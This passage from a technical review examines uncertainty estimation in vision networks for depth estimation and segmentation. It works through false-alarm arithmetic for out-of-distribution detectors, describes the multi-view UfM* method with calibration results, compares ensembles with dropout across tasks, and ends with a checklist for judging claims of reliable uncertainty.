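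To hand over to a person, a vision system must recognize images on which the whole depth map may be wrong. Landgraf (2025), in *Efficient Estimation and Exploitation of Predictive Uncertainties in Deep Learning-based Machine Vision*, gives feedback to human operators as one motive for estimating uncertainty, but does not test it. The closest experiment to a test of this in driving is by Hornauer and colleagues, who showed images of Indian streets to networks trained on German ones. It measures how well a detector separates the two sets of images, but not how a driver would respond to the alarms.

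### How many alarms are real

Suppose a car takes 1,000 images, 10 of them unfamiliar, and the alarm threshold accepts 95% of familiar images. The other 5% of the 990 familiar images cause 49.5 false alarms on average, whichever detector the car uses. The table applies the FPR95 values that Hornauer and colleagues measured for two detectors on Indian roads, and adds a perfect detector for comparison.

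| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 | Unfamiliar images caught | All alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.89 | 25% | 7.5 of 10 | 57 | 13% |
| Dropout | 0.53 | 93% | 0.7 of 10 | 50 | 1% |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0% | 10 of 10 | 59.5 | 17% |

The reconstruction detector finds most of the unfamiliar images, but about seven in every eight of its alarms are false. Even with the perfect detector, five in every six alarms would be false, because the threshold alone sets the number of false alarms. If the car takes ten images a second, a false alarm occurs every two seconds on average. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the alarms would come in bursts.

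An AUROC of 0.89 sounds better than this because it compares one unfamiliar image with one familiar image at a time. In use, each unfamiliar image is ranked against 990 familiar ones. On average, 11% of those, or about 106 images, score higher.

The mix of test images also makes the detector look more useful than it would be on the road. On the test's 300 unfamiliar and 652 familiar images, the same detector and threshold give 225 correct alarms and about 33 false ones, so 87% of the alarms are correct. The area under the precision-recall curve is 0.88 with the Indian images as the target, but it would also be much lower if only 1% of the images were unfamiliar.

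A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more unfamiliar images. The threshold would have to accept 99.2% of familiar images for half the alarms to be real, assuming the car still caught 7.5 unfamiliar ones. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 shows how many unfamiliar images a detector catches at that setting. A test with 652 familiar images can hardly measure this, because only about five of them would set off false alarms.

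A good AUROC is therefore a reason to test a detector further, but not to connect it to an alarm. Whether 57 alarms per 1,000 images are acceptable depends on what happens after each alarm. A robot could slow down slightly each time with little disruption, but a driver who had to take over that often would soon ignore the warnings.

### Disagreement across successive views

Most tests treat images separately, but a robot sees the same chair in many successive frames. If the predicted position of the chair jumps between frames, at least some of the predictions are wrong. *UfM\** uses these jumps to estimate uncertainty, with one run of the network per frame.

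1. Run the depth network on the new frame.
2. Group neighbouring pixels into three-dimensional Gaussians, each of which represents a patch of surface as a blob with a position and a shape.
3. Project the new blobs and those stored from earlier frames into the current image, and match the ones that overlap there. The matching ignores whether their depths agree, because that is what the next step measures.
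4. Compute the squared distance between matched blobs, add it to a running average stored with the blob, and merge the two.
5. For each pixel, average the disagreement stored in the nearby blobs. Add the result to the variance that the network predicts, if it predicts one.

The distance depends on both position and shape. For two blobs of the same shape, it is the distance between their centres. If a chair keeps shifting by 0.3 metres, the disagreement is 0.09 square metres. Adding this to a predicted variance of 0.04 square metres gives 0.13, which raises the stated uncertainty from 0.2 to 0.36 metres.

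The table gives results on the 100 ScanNet sequences for networks trained on NYU Depth v2. The first calibration error compares the estimated probability that the true depth is within 25% of the prediction with how often this is true. The second is calculated from the calibration curve. The energy and memory figures are for the uncertainty estimate alone.

| Method | Calibration error, within 25% | Calibration error, curve | Energy per image | Memory |
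|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian head | 0.24 | 0.19 | 10 mJ | 0.01 MB |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1,857 mJ | 1,245 MB |
| Gaussian head with UfM\* | 0.13 | 0.13 | 61 mJ | 0.24 MB |
| Ensemble with UfM\*, one member per frame | 0.12 | 0.13 | 66 mJ | 1,245 MB |

Adding UfM\* to a single Gaussian network gave 24% and 28% lower errors than the ensemble on two measures of calibration, using 3% of the energy and 0.02% of the memory. The two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap on the first measure but not the second. All methods ran on the same sequences, so a sequence-by-sequence comparison would be more precise than these intervals suggest. UfM\* also ran at 30 frames per second on the processor of a miniature car, using 63 millijoules per image.

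Most of the gain came from pixels where the ensemble was confident and wrong. However, UfM\* overestimated the uncertainty of some pixels with accurate depths. This trade-off suits a robot that must avoid obstacles better than one that must pass through narrow doorways.

The method depends on knowing how the camera moved, and it assumes that nothing else in the scene moves. A passing pedestrian can cause high disagreement even if every depth is right. There is no disagreement when a surface has appeared in only one frame, or when the network makes the same mistake from every angle, so the method can't detect errors in those cases.

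The last weakness matters most on very unfamiliar images. On outdoor scenes, where the indoor networks predicted depth accurately at almost no pixels, the estimated uncertainty was far too low with or without UfM\*. A network trained on rooms may place a whole street within a few metres, so its predictions can differ by only a few metres even though its errors are tens of metres. UfM\* is therefore promising for weighting depths in a map of a building, but its calibration gain on ScanNet is not evidence that a robot could use it to decide when to call for help outdoors.

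### Whether the results carry over to other vision tasks

Semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel, is the natural comparison with depth estimation. A label is either right or wrong, so there is no error in metres to compare with the uncertainty. A segmentation network also produces a probability for each label without an added method. Depth results about how well uncertainty ranks errors might carry over to segmentation, but results about the ratio of error to uncertainty have no direct counterpart.

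Gustafsson and colleagues got better results from ensembles than from dropout on depth completion, and they ran the same comparison on segmentation. They again trained on synthetic street scenes and tested on real ones, this time from Cityscapes. They also varied the number of networks or dropout samples, which earlier comparisons had kept fixed. To measure chance variation, they trained 33 networks for depth and 26 for segmentation, and drew many ensembles from each pool.

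Ensembles won there too. Adding members improved their calibration on both tasks, but adding samples to dropout improved its calibration on segmentation and steadily worsened it on depth. An engineer who had tuned dropout on segmentation would have wrongly concluded that more samples would help on depth too. Depth completion is also easier than estimating depth from a single image, because the lidar points fix the scale of the scene.

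*A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) repeats the approach of the earlier Depth Anything V2 depth study, adding uncertainty methods to a segmentation network built on SAM2, a foundation model for outlining objects. The table shows the percentage of wrongly labelled pixels that fell in the more uncertain half of their image, with the calibration error in percentage points in brackets. Rain and fog are simulated.

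| Method | Streets | Rooms | Streets in rain | Streets in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label probabilities alone | 76% (1.0) | 81% (16.8) | 81% (5.1) | 80% (3.1) |
| Flips and rescaling | 81% (1.8) | 77% (3.0) | 84% (0.8) | 77% (7.5) |
| Dropout | 80% (1.3) | 77% (13.2) | 78% (5.3) | 81% (5.7) |
| Sub-ensemble | 92% (0.7) | 80% (11.2) | 83% (7.1) | 89% (4.8) |
| Evidential | 51% (5.0) | 75% (7.1) | 75% (12.2) | 67% (14.3) |

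The most consistent result across tasks is that ensembles detect errors better than dropout. The sub-ensemble did so on all four segmentation datasets and on both rooms and streets in the depth study, and full ensembles did so in both of Gustafsson and colleagues' experiments. In Landgraf's thesis, a single network trained to imitate an ensemble gave uncertainties at least as good as the ensemble's on both tasks, with roughly a tenth of the computation.

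The rest of the ranking is less stable. Flips and rescaling had the best calibration in rain and the second worst in fog, although both sets show the same kind of street. On indoor images, the plain label probabilities found the most errors but had the worst calibration. The evidential network found the fewest errors on every set, but on depth it ranked anywhere from first to last. Evidential segmentation uses a different distribution and loss from evidential depth estimation, so its failure here neither confirms nor refutes the depth results. Landgraf and colleagues report one value per method, without a spread over training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

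Running times also differ between tasks. A sub-ensemble took at most 2.8 times as long as the plain network on depth, but more than five times as long on segmentation, where flipping and rescaling were clearly faster.

For a new vision task, an ensemble is a reasonable first choice if there is enough computing time. Methods that need less computing time have to be ranked again on that task, preferably in the weather or building where the system will work.

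### A checklist for claims of reliable uncertainty

1. **Does the score match the intended use?** AUSE supports a claim about discarding pixels. It does not support one about safety margins or handing over to a driver.
2. **How many unfamiliar test sets are there, and how far are they from the training images?** A single distant set is too easy. At least one set should show the same kind of scene from another source, and each set needs its own result.
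3. **Does the paper report size as well as ranking?** The size ratio should appear separately for near and far pixels, and for familiar and unfamiliar images.
4. **How many alarms would be false in use?** The paper should give the share of unfamiliar images it assumes, or at least enough of the detection curve for readers to insert their own.
5. **How strong were the attacks?** A claim of robustness needs the size of the change, the number of steps and a test in which the attacker also tries to keep the uncertainty low.
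6. **How many times did the researchers train each method?** A lead that is smaller than the spread between runs may disappear in the next run. *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels* averages four runs of each retrained network.
7. **Did the researchers fit anything on the test images?** This includes thresholds, correction constants, penalty weights and the moment at which training stopped. The same paper divides KITTI's 652 test images by drive and uses one half for fitting and the other for scoring. A random division would have put nearly identical frames in both halves.
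8. **Did the competing methods get a fair chance?** If the new method has a noise output, the ensemble needs one too. The paper should also give depth errors for every method, because more accurate depths alone improve negative log-likelihood.
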